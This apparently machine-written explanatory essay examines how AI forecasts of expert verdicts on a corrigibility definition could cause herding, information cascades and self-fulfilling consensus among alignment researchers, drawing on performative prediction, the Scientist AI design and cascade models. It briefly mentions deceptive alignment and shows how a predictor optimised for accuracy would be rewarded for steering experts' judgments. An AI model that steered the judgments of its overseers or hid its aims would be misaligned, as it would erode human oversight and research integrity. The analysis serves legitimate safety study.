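# Herding and self-fulfilling consensus when researchers consult forecasts of their own field's judgments

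## Forecasts of expert verdicts and the argument against relying on them

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Experiments can answer many of its questions but not others, such as what corrigibility should mean. (A corrigible AI system lets its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or working around them.) Researchers have proposed competing definitions, and an AI model trained to make predictions could appear to help by forecasting which one the field's experts will end up accepting. If researchers consult such forecasts and adjust their own views to match, the forecasts may help produce the agreement they predict. Herding is when people bring their judgments into line with those of others, for whatever reason, and a consensus that forms this way can look solid and be wrong.

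Suppose a researcher has drafted a definition of corrigibility and is deciding whether to spend the next year building on it. She asks an AI predictor what share of alignment experts will accept the definition, and it predicts 62%. This is a verdict forecast, a prediction of the judgment a field's experts will reach on a question. Here the verdict is the share of experts who accept the definition. She has learned something about her colleagues' views, but whether this is also evidence about the definition depends on how good they are at judging definitions.

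### Why anyone would ask

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a clear metric improves, such as a language model's error at predicting internet text. Normal science, which includes fields like physics and biology, involves fuzzier questions, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether an experiment was good, but researchers can keep testing their ideas with experiments and can use mathematics. Conceptual research has little of either. A conceptual question is one whose answers people judge mainly by argument, because no experiment or proof settles it. Carlsmith's standard examples of conceptual research are philosophy and futurism, along with some political debate.

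Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how it can be checked, so he excludes relativity, which was an enormous conceptual breakthrough but which physicists could test. He includes attempts to formalize the notions that alignment depends on, such as agency, and a definition of corrigibility clearly belongs with those. He calls the human record of evaluating this sort of work "pretty weak", and he thinks disagreements about it are much more widespread, persistent and hard to resolve than those in the empirical sciences. But he adds that philosophers often agree on which work is good even when they disagree on the answers. A forecast that experts will find a paper strong may therefore be more reliable than a forecast that they will accept its conclusion.

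Our researcher therefore has no experiment to run and some reason to distrust her own judgment. She could get a forecast of an expert panel's conclusion in seconds, whereas convening the panel would take months.

Machine-learning researchers have been working toward such forecasts for some time. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) addresses the slow judgments that people reach through analysis, outside reading and discussion, such as those involved in medical advice and criminal trials. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) is closer to the corrigibility case. Human experts rated its 951 critiques of position texts on topics including AI safety, decision theory and normative ethics. The ratings cover several qualities, including how central the critique's target is to the position, how well the attack succeeds,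 and how much of the critique is dead weight. Current models with greater general capabilities score higher on the dataset. If that pattern continues, predictions of expert opinion should improve even if nobody works on them specifically. But a high score only shows that a model matches the experts' ratings, which may be wrong, and rating a single critique is a much smaller task than predicting what a field will conclude.

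Forecasts of expert verdicts can be scored once the experts have voted, which is a better reason than convenience to ask about experts instead of truth. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) apply this idea in *Reciprocal Scoring* by rewarding forecasters in one group for closely predicting the median forecast of another. In a randomized experiment, these forecasters were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. The team then had panels of highly accurate forecasters predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, a question with no observable answer. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, but it gives some support to the idea that predicting opinion can be a decent way to find the truth, at least when the people whose opinions are predicted have proved themselves on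 many questions that did resolve, a record that alignment experts lack on definitions of corrigibility.

Karger and colleagues also describe a case where predicting opinion differs from predicting the truth. A forecaster has read an article in an uncommon language, which nobody on the other team is likely to see. The article changes her own estimate, but she would score better by leaving it out. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so she does best to use what she knows. This result depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each person has only a 1% chance, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

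A novel objection to a definition is probably more like the 1% case. If a predictor's calculations produce such an objection but also show that the experts are unlikely to find it before they vote, the predictor would forecast that they will accept the definition, and the forecast would be accurate.

### Truth queries and verdict forecasts in the Scientist AI design

Scientist AI, a system proposed by the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, is designed to keep the two questions apart and to predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its central component, the Predictor, is a trained model that takes a statement and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an output of 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions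 and a fixed body of data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal account of the design.

The Scaffold is auditable code around the Predictor that controls whether a probability is released or withheld. It can first have the Predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harms that the designers have listed. In an example from LawZero, a user enters the claim that certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the claim a probability of 55% and estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing that figure, so the Scaffold withholds it.

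The step in the design that matters most for expert verdicts happens before training. Most text consists of people's claims, and a model that treats those claims as facts will absorb many falsehoods. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to sort every record into one of two forms, a process they call contextualization. Direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven statements go in as facts. Everything else goes in as a communication act, which records that a named source asserted x on a given date in a given venue. A claim on the Flat Earth Society's website becomes a true record of what the society wrote, and implies nothing by itself about the Earth. The truth of x becomes a hidden variable for the Predictor to estimate, and any explanation of why somebody asserted x must include that variable. The paper sets requirements for contextualization but does not supply a finished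 algorithm, so it is unclear how cleanly the sorting would work in practice.

For corrigibility, this means that "Expert A asserts that definition D captures corrigibility" and "definition D captures corrigibility" are separate statements, and a user can ask about either. A truth query is a question about whether a claim is true, regardless of what experts will say. The researcher who read "62% will" asked for a verdict forecast instead. Bengio and colleagues recommend the factual form to anyone who wants the Predictor's own estimate, because the communication-act form "would only tell us what a human would say".

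The 62% takes a little extra work to produce, since the Predictor handles only statements that are true or false. For a panel of 100 experts, an application could ask for the probability that at least one of them will accept definition D, then at least two, and so on up to all 100. The average of those hundred probabilities is exactly the expected share:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{100}\right] = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} P(K \ge k),$$

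where K is the number who accept. A truth query about the same definition might also happen to return 0.62. On a screen the two figures would look alike, though the first is a head count and the second is a degree of confidence. They can also diverge as far as you like. If definition D has a flaw that experts will need ten years to find, a very good predictor could give a low answer to the truth query and a high forecast for next year's survey.

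Users will be tempted to read a verdict forecast as an answer to a truth query, partly through carelessness, but also because expert opinion is evidence, often the best a non-specialist can get. The questions "Is D adequate?" and "Will experts find D adequate?" are also worded almost identically.

The truth query also has limits. Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy argument provides "guarantees for such determinate claims only", meaning claims that are definitely true or definitely false. "Red is the best color" is not determinate, and contextualization would turn it into a report of someone's preference. They take no side on moral claims and do not promise convergence on moral truth, if it exists. "Definition D is adequate" could easily be indeterminate too, because it doesn't specify which systems the definition is for or what purpose it serves. The researcher could make the claim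 determinate, for example "no agent that satisfies D ever disables its off switch in environments of class E", and somebody might even prove it. But she would then be asking a narrower question than the one she started with.

A vague conceptual question may have no determinate answer, but what experts will say about it in a survey is always determinate. The accuracy argument therefore applies to a forecast of their verdict, but may not apply to a query about the truth. A careful user could choose the verdict forecast for that reason and later forget that it predicts what experts will say, rather than what is true.

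Sharpening the claim still leaves a difficulty, because nearly everything on record about corrigibility is somebody's assertion. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual queries keep their intended meaning in fields where direct observations are scarce, and they say this assumption needs empirical testing. They suggest, as one test, posing both forms of query about the same claim and checking whether the answers are consistent. If the Predictor has little except testimony to work from, its answer to a truth query could be close to a weighted summary of expert opinion.

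### The argument in five premises

None of this makes it a mistake for one researcher to look at one forecast. The case against relying on verdict forecasts concerns what happens when much of a field does so, over years. It goes like this:

1. Researchers read the forecast before they judge the question themselves.
2. Reading it moves some of their verdicts toward it.
3. The verdicts that moved carry less independent evidence.
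4. Verdicts direct people and money, so research narrows.
5. The narrowed research supplies the evidence for later forecasts, so errors persist.

The conclusion is lock-in, a state in which a view persists because the means of correcting it have weakened. Even if only the first three premises hold, a consensus is weaker evidence than its size suggests, which a field could allow for if it knew. If premise 4 also holds, the field loses alternatives that it would otherwise have explored. The damage sustains itself only if premise 5 holds too. The argument does not assume a dishonest system. The Scientist AI design has a rule called consequence-invariance, which bars training from rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers, but readers can still follow whatever it predicts.

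Whether researchers see the forecast first depends on habit and timing. Premise 1 holds if forecasts are easy to get, arrive early, and reach people who have not yet written down their own view. A researcher can also hear the forecast from a colleague without opening the tool. The premise fails if people commit to a judgment before they look, or if whoever runs the system withholds the forecast until they have.

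Premise 2 is a causal claim, and agreement between forecast and verdict cannot establish it, because an accurate forecast matches the experts' verdict even if no expert sees it. Testing the premise requires an estimate of the no-forecast baseline, the verdict the field would have reached if nobody had released a forecast. That estimate comes from comparing people who saw a forecast with similar people who saw none or saw a different one. The direction of the effect matters as well as its size, because a few readers will react against a predicted consensus. In the extreme case, releasing the forecast makes it true, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues allow for in their design.

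Premise 3 depends largely on why the verdict changed. Suppose a doubtful researcher sees the 62% forecast, rereads the definition, and discovers that her objection rested on a misreading. Her new verdict is still evidence, and probably better evidence than her old one. If she instead simply goes along with the forecast, her vote repeats information already in it, much of which came from experts' published opinions, and anyone who tallies the votes counts that information again. The premise requires that this kind of deference be common and hard for outsiders to spot. A researcher who openly says that she deferred does little harm, since readers can discount her vote.

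Premise 4 holds only if verdicts draw money and people toward the favoured approach. A grant committee could respond to the 62% by funding work that builds on definition D, but it could just as well decide that D has enough support and fund a rival. The premise depends on the net effect of such decisions on how the field divides its people and money among competing approaches. Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field without many experts, which suggests that a handful of decisions could shift that division considerably in either direction. Narrowing the range of approaches must also harm the field, which it would not do if the abandoned approaches were hopeless.

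If the loop closes, it does so at premise 5. It can't close within a single training run of the Scientist AI, because the dataset is fixed and excludes the consequences of released predictions. But Bengio and colleagues allow later observations of those consequences into a larger dataset for a subsequent run. That dataset would include, as communication acts, papers by researchers who had read the old forecast. Premise 5 requires the next Predictor to give these papers roughly the weight it would give independent opinions, but it might not. The records include sources and dates, and the Predictor is meant to be able to model the effects of its own released answers, so in principle it could discount an opinion that an earlier forecast had shaped. It would need good evidence about which researchers had read which forecasts, and ordinary papers rarely contain any.

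Premise 5 also requires a serious error that is not corrected from outside. Such corrections do sometimes happen. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test hypotheses about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well to hide other aims, although the subject used to be mostly theoretical. A future experiment might similarly test ideas about corrigibility and expose a bad definition that the whole field had accepted. But someone would have to think of running it, which is harder to count on when everyone in the field works from the same definition.

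## How a forecast can change the verdict it forecasts

Under Premise 2, reading a forecast moves some researchers' verdicts toward it. Social scientists have argued about effects like this for nearly a century. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible. As Perdomo (2025) summarizes his reasoning in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, people who hear a public prediction can act in ways that make it false. In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton described the opposite case, in which a prediction comes true because people believe it. The title of his essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, became the usual name for this effect.

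Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with social predictions in general, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with election polls. Both had to get around an apparent regress. If a forecaster adjusts a forecast to account for how people will react, people will react to the adjusted forecast, which then needs adjusting again, and so on. According to *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani's later reply to a critic, this regress originally led people to think that correct public prediction might be impossible.

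A forecast can still be correct after people react to it if it is a fixed point of the reaction function g. Let g(p) be the verdict that results when somebody announces forecast p, with both numbers running from 0 to 1. The forecast is self-fulfilling if g(p) = p. Suppose g is continuous, which means that the verdict never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. If someone announces 0, the verdict can't be lower than the forecast, and if someone announces 1, it can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1. A forecaster who announces that number has already allowed for the reaction and doesn't need to adjust the forecast again. This result is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both of the 1954 papers used.

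The theorem has limits. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of market exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Even where a self-fulfilling forecast exists, there may be several, and they may lead to different verdicts.

### Case A: deferring researchers split as the forecast does

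Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 450 of them would accept our researcher's definition of corrigibility if nobody released a forecast. The no-forecast baseline s is then 45%. Somebody releases a forecast, and 300 of the researchers, a fair cross-section of the field, adopt it instead of judging for themselves, so the deference share w is 0.3. The other 700 still judge the definition on its merits, and 45% of them, or 315, accept it.

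The result depends on what it means to adopt a percentage. Perhaps the deferring researchers divide in the same proportion as the forecast. If the forecast is 65%, then 195 of the 300 accept, and the total is 510. In general the verdict v is

$$v = (1-w)s + wp.$$

The same formula holds if the verdict is everyone's average confidence in the definition and each person moves 30% of the way from her own view to the forecast.

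A forecast is self-fulfilling when v = p, which gives (1 − w)p = (1 − w)s. For any w below 1, p must then equal s, so the only forecast that comes true is the one that matches what the field would have concluded anyway.

Mistakes also shrink, because each round multiplies the remaining error by w. The 65% forecast was 20 points above the baseline, but the verdict it produced, 51%, is only 6 points above. For that round, a bare majority of the field favours a definition that most members would otherwise have rejected. If each later forecast repeats the previous verdict, the next verdict is 46.8%, which is 1.8 points too high, and a round later the error is about half a point.

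This recovery is slower the more researchers defer to the forecast. With w = 0.9, a 20-point error takes 22 rounds to fall below 2 points, and a round might be a year or more. With w = 1, every forecast is self-fulfilling because nobody is judging the definition. The recovery also requires that the researchers who don't defer keep judging the definition as they would have without a forecast. If they start to absorb the views of colleagues who did defer, s itself changes. But with a modest deference share and a stable baseline, this kind of influence doesn't create a lasting false consensus.

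### Case B: deferring researchers join the predicted majority

A researcher who is 62% confident in a definition still has to choose whether to build her project on it or on something else, and a committee has to either fund a proposal or turn it down. People who face a yes-or-no decision may care only whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

So suppose that the 300 deferring researchers all join whichever side the forecast favours. The 315 independent acceptances stay as they were, and the formula becomes

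$$v = \begin{cases} (1-w)s + w & \text{if } p > 0.5,\\ (1-w)s & \text{if } p \le 0.5.\end{cases}$$

Any forecast above 50% now leads 61.5% of the field to accept the definition, and any other forecast leads 31.5% to accept it. Either figure is therefore self-fulfilling if the predictor's operators announce it as their forecast. The definition, the arguments for it and the people judging it are the same in both cases.

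Even announcing the true baseline doesn't help. If the forecast is 45%, all 300 deferring researchers reject the definition, and acceptance falls to 31.5%. The field now appears to reject it by 37 points, when it would have rejected it by 10 without the forecast.

For a forecast to turn a minority view into a majority, the upper verdict has to exceed one half:

$$(1-w)s + w > 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \frac{0.5 - s}{1 - s}.$$

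At s = 0.45 the right-hand side is 0.05/0.55, so deference by about 9% of the field is enough to flip the verdict. At s = 0.30 it takes about 29%, and at s = 0.10 about 44%. Verdicts on close questions are therefore the easiest to flip, and close questions are also where a predictor is most likely to get the winning side wrong by accident. A 6-point error turns a correct forecast of 45% into 51%, which moves the field to 61.5%. If the next forecast repeats that verdict, the field does not return to 45%, whereas in Case A the same error would fade within a few rounds.

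Simon had already noticed this possibility. The online essay *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes a passage on election polls that matches his 1954 argument. There is always at least one prediction that the vote will confirm without changing the winner. But the vote may also confirm other predictions that, if published, would defeat the candidate who would have won. In our example, the outcome would confirm either 31.5% or 61.5%, but only 61.5% changes the winner.

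These results don't depend on the sharp cutoff at 50%, which real people would blur. Suppose that none of the deferring researchers accept the definition when the forecast is 45% or below, all of them accept it at 55% or above, and the share who accept rises linearly in between. The reaction function is then continuous, and 31.5% and 61.5% are still self-fulfilling. A third self-fulfilling forecast appears at 51.75%, but it is unstable. If each new forecast repeats the last verdict, a forecast that starts slightly above 51.75% rises to 61.5%, and one that starts slightly below falls to 31.5%.

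Whether repeated forecasting enlarges or shrinks errors depends on how steeply the verdict reacts to the forecast. Between 45% and 55%, each extra point of forecast adds three points to the verdict, so errors grow. In Case A each extra point adds only 0.3, so they shrink. A continuous reaction function can have more than one fixed point only if, somewhere along it, the verdict moves at least as much as the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, builds a smooth example about a startup whose investors read a forecast of its success. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% makes that figure come true, although 80% is unstable. Without a forecast, the startup's chance of success is 40%. If a forecaster starts there and keeps correcting for the reaction, the forecasts fall to 10% and never reach 80% or 90%, though those are equally self-consistent.

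Influence alone isn't enough for premise 2 to threaten a field. In both cases, 30% of researchers defer to the forecast. The field recovers from an error if they split in the forecast's proportions, but the error can become permanent if they all side with the predicted winner. Experiments that measure how far people move toward a number they have seen are informative, but to distinguish the two cases they would also need to test whether responses jump at some threshold.

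### Readers who react against the forecast

Some readers will resist a predicted consensus, either from temperament or because they think that a neglected view needs defenders. If the 300 responsive researchers all join the predicted losing side, the two outcomes of Case B change places. A forecast above 50% yields 31.5% acceptance and a forecast at or below 50% yields 61.5%, so no single number can be announced and come true. The theorem from 1954 doesn't apply, because the reaction function jumps. (A jump alone isn't fatal. Case B has one too, but there the verdict never falls as the forecast rises, and Heitzig points to a theorem by Knaster and Tarski that guarantees a fixed point under that condition.)

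*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If forecasters predict few infections, the government imposes no lockdown and infections rise, whereas if they predict many, a lockdown keeps infections low. Something like this may have happened in 2014, when one projection put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. That was a gross overestimate, but it helped prompt the international response that averted the worst.

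Boeken's remedy is to make the forecast conditional on the factor through which it influences the outcome, as climate scientists do when they forecast temperatures for a given emissions scenario. This works only if the forecast can't affect the outcome in any other way. For example, the predictor's operators could forecast the verdict on a definition of corrigibility, given that a grant committee funds work on it. But researchers would also read the forecast themselves and might react to it directly.

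Contrarians who respond gradually cause much less trouble. If the 300 split in the opposite proportion to the forecast, exactly one forecast is self-fulfilling, at about 47.3%, which is close to the baseline. A few contrarians would even help in a Case B field, because they partly offset the researchers who follow the predicted winner.

### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this old problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

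Their framework describes a predictive model by its parameters θ. When someone deploys the model, people react, and the data that follow have a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an observation Z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

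A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

It is performatively stable if no other model predicts better on the data that this particular model brings about:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

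The two formulas differ only in the distribution. To check optimality, you test each candidate model on the distribution it would produce, while to check stability, you test every candidate on the distribution the current model has produced. If engineers retrain a stable model on fresh data, they get the same model back. For a forecast of a single share, scored by squared error, stability means g(p) = p.

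A biased-coin example from the same paper shows that the stable and optimal models can differ. A feature X equals +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability of heads is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's natural bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

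When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and X = +1, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of about 72.2%, and the true probability after that forecast is exactly the same. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the true probability is then only 72.5%. It still scores slightly better, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

A predictor of expert verdicts could improve its score in the same way. Suppose its designers pick a researcher at random, record 1 if she accepts the definition and 0 if she doesn't, and take the squared difference from the forecast as the loss. In the Case B field, the average loss is 0.216 at the 31.5% verdict and 0.237 at the 61.5% verdict. Both verdicts are stable, but only 31.5% is optimal, because the field is more united there. It also happens to be on the side the field would have taken without a forecast.

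That is luck, and it doesn't hold if deference is lopsided. Suppose researchers follow a forecast that the definition will win but ignore a forecast that it will lose. The self-fulfilling verdicts are now 45%, which is the field's real opinion, and 61.5%. The average loss is 0.248 at 45% and 0.237 at 61.5%, so the performatively optimal forecast is 61.5%, which creates a majority that didn't exist. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for optimizing performative risk directly. That goal is sensible in many settings, but it would reward a predictor of expert opinion for steering the experts.

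Consequence-invariance in the Scientist AI design is meant to remove that reward, but it doesn't reduce the number of self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig notes that the Scaffold would then have to choose among them.

### What a good track record leaves open

Suppose the original Case B field had one predictor whose operators always announce 31.5% and another whose operators always announce 61.5%. Both would have a perfect record if judged by how closely the field's verdict matches the forecast. The first forecasts a rejection that the field would have reached anyway, although by a smaller margin. The second reverses the result, and further scoring would never reveal this. Perdomo makes the same point in general terms. When a forecast is valid in this way, the outcomes look exactly as if they came from the predictor's own model, so an observer could easily conclude that the predictor is very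 accurate and has no influence.

Among the 700 researchers who judged for themselves, acceptance is 45% under either forecast. Anyone who could identify these researchers could recover the field's real opinion from their votes, but a published vote count doesn't show who they are.

Perdomo's main result is that forecasters can always achieve this sort of validity, however people react, even if the reaction jumps at a threshold. His standard is that the forecast errors average out to nearly zero, both overall and when weighted by any function from a chosen set of tests:

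$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\,\right| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every test } c,$$

where x is the information about a case, p the forecast and y the outcome. To meet the standard, a forecaster runs an algorithm that keeps correcting its own past errors as outcomes arrive, saves the prediction rule from every round, and afterwards picks one of the saved rules at random for each new forecast.

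Choosing the forecast at random gets around the problem of the contrarians. In the field where 300 researchers join the predicted losing side, the forecaster could announce exactly 50% about 62% of the time and slightly over 50% the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average verdict would both be 50%, but each individual forecast would miss by 11.5 or 18.5 points. These forecasts are valid by Perdomo's standard, as long as the tests are continuous and can't separate two nearly identical numbers, but a researcher would learn very little from them about any particular definition.

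The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For a single test and 95% confidence, the part of Perdomo's bound that comes from limited sampling is about 0.69 after 100 forecasts, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1. It falls to about 0.07 after 10,000 forecasts. The actual error is usually smaller than bounds like this suggest, but alignment researchers have far fewer than 10,000 comparable conceptual questions with recorded verdicts.

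Perdomo shows that valid forecasts are possible, but gives an example in which a valid forecast isn't valuable. In it, the true probability of an event is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more is valid, but has the worst possible squared error, about 0.25, because the event then happens about half the time. A forecaster who announces 0% or 100% has an error of just 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must steer outcomes as well as forecast them accurately. That seems right if the outcome is a patient's health. But if the outcome is a field's judgment about a definition, steering it toward 0% or 100% would produce near-unanimity for or against the definition, whatever its merits. Predictive accuracy can't be the only goal in that setting, because a field's verdicts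 need to respond to the arguments.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) shows how much harm a search for accuracy can do. It studies a collective-risk game in which each player can pay to cooperate. If enough players do, everyone is safe, and otherwise everyone risks losing what they have. A predictor announces who will cooperate, and the players believe it completely. Each player then cooperates only if the forecast puts the others exactly one short of the target, because only then does her own contribution look decisive. After each round, the predictor forecasts that the players will repeat what they just did.

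In a game where 100 players need at least 50 cooperators to reach a target, a first forecast that names exactly 50 people comes true, because each of them expects 49 others to cooperate and joins them, while everyone else stays out. If the forecast names 60, nobody cooperates because everyone thinks the target will be met without her. If it names 30, nobody cooperates because everyone thinks the target is out of reach. A forecast of 49 leads the 51 people it left out to cooperate, which meets the target for one round, but the next forecast then names those 51 and nobody cooperates. If the first forecast is equally likely to name any number of people from 0 to 100, there is about a 99% chance that cooperation ends up at zero. The predictor then correctly forecasts no cooperation in every later round.

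Góis and colleagues prove this more generally. When everyone belongs to one group that needs at least two cooperators to succeed, the chance of ending with no cooperation approaches certainty as the group grows. A forecast of success could be just as accurate, but retraining for accuracy almost never leads to that outcome. In simulations on networks of 20 players, predictors trained for accuracy also led to very low cooperation, except where the target was very low. The players in this model are more calculating and more credulous than researchers, and judging a definition doesn't involve contributing to a common pot. But testing an unpopular definition might have a similar structure, if the work is worthwhile only when enough colleagues join in and everyone has read a forecast that they won't.

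In another version of the model, trust in the predictor depends on its past accuracy. With a chain of three players, the most accurate policy is to predict that nobody will cooperate. That prediction is always correct, so trust climbs toward 100%. If researchers respond to accuracy in the same way, w will rise above 0.3. Raising it to 0.5 increases the upper self-fulfilling verdict in the Case B field from 61.5% to 72.5%. Once w is above 0.5, a forecast can produce a majority for any definition, including one that no researcher would have accepted on her own.

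## How deference to a forecast loses information

Cases A and B stipulated that 300 researchers deferred to the forecast, but economists have shown that correct reasoning can lead people to defer even when they have no urge to conform. Each person cares only about being right, treats other people's choices as evidence, and weighs that evidence correctly. The group still loses most of what its members know, as premise 3 describes.

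### How a cascade starts

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example in which 100 people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has a private tip, and the tips are all equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer the first person's tip. It cancels his own, so he relies on the initial 51% and goes to A too. He would have gone there whatever his tip, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and faces the same problem he did. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee suggests that academics who choose a currently "hot" topic are under the same kind of influence.

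One version of the model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) is easy to apply to our definition of corrigibility. Suppose definition D is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. Each researcher studies it alone and gets a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. The researchers then announce their verdicts one after another, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. They combine evidence by Bayes' rule, so a favourable signal multiplies the odds that D is adequate by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/7.

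Asha goes first and has only her own signal. She accepts D if the signal is favourable and rejects it otherwise, so everyone can tell from her verdict what her signal was. If she accepts, Ben, who goes second, also accepts when his own signal is favourable. When it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel, the odds return to even, and he tosses a coin to decide.

Carla has now heard two acceptances. Asha's certainly reflects a favourable signal, but Ben's may have come from the coin. After Asha's verdict, Ben accepts with probability 0.85 if D is adequate and 0.65 if it isn't, so his acceptance multiplies the odds by only 17/13. Before Carla considers her own evidence, the odds are

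$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{17}{13}=\frac{119}{39}\approx 3.05,$$

which is a probability of 75.3%. An unfavourable signal of her own would lower this to 56.7%, and she should still accept. Since she accepts either way, her verdict gives the fourth researcher no new information about D. He is in the position she was in, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, a state in which people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so that later choices reveal nothing new.

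Two early rejections start a cascade of rejection in the same way. If Asha and Ben disagree, their signals cancel and Carla starts afresh, but that happens only 21% of the time. After ten researchers, the chance that no cascade has started is about 0.04%. With p as the chance that a signal is right, the chance that the field settles on the wrong verdict is

$$P(\text{wrong cascade})=\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

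which is 24.7% when p = 0.7. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so listening to the others saves her only about five points. If 101 researchers had instead written down their verdicts alone, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 questions.

The error rate depends on how people break ties. Haddadan and Gao (2026), in *Social Learning of Ranking*, assume that people break them by following their own signal. Ben's verdict is then as informative as Asha's, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%. This is still much higher than the error rate of a majority of independent judgments.

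Researchers don't give their verdicts strictly one after another, but Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a rough order is enough for a cascade. They also note that people don't need to see individual verdicts, because a running count of acceptances minus rejections has the same effect. A verdict forecast that draws on such a count could therefore keep a cascade going among people who never look at one another's votes.

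### Five sources of agreement

A field's agreement about D may come from reputational herding rather than a cascade. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, describe managers who copy other managers' investments and ignore their own substantive information because they worry about their reputations. This can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society. Scharfstein and Stein thought that it required good forecasters to have correlated signals, so that a manager who agreed with others would look able. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, show that the correlation isn't necessary apart from degenerate cases, so reputational herding can arise more easily.

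In a cascade, Carla accepts D because she has concluded that it is probably adequate, whereas a reputational herder may accept it while privately thinking it is inadequate. The difference matters for verdict forecasts because a researcher who wants to avoid standing alone cares less about whether D is adequate than about how her colleagues will vote. The forecast predicts their votes before she has to commit herself.

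Agreement can also come from a self-fulfilling forecast, a shared source of error, or good reasons. All five causes would look the same in a published vote count, but changing the conditions of the vote affects them differently.

| Source of the agreement | Test case |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | Show later researchers the private notes behind the early verdicts. If most of the notes oppose D, people who had followed the verdicts change sides. |
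| Reputational herding | Repeat the vote anonymously. Support for D falls, although nobody has learned anything new about it. |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | Announce 31.5% to half of the Case B field and 61.5% to the other half. Each half confirms the number it heard. |
| Shared source of error | Have researchers judge D alone, with no forecast. They still accept it, because they all learned the subject from the same mistaken paper. |
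| Justified agreement | Have researchers judge D alone, starting from different papers and assumptions. They still accept it, and their reasons survive criticism. |

These causes can occur together. For example, a forecast can start a cascade, and people with careers to protect can then keep it going.

Shared error is the hardest to detect, because keeping researchers apart doesn't remove it. The figure of one in 77,000 holds only if the researchers judge independently and from independent evidence. If a paper everyone has read has a 10% chance of misleading them all, the majority will be wrong at least 10% of the time, however many researchers vote. Alignment researchers have read much of the same work, so a secret ballot would protect them less than it would if their evidence were independent.

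### When people see a forecast instead of earlier choices

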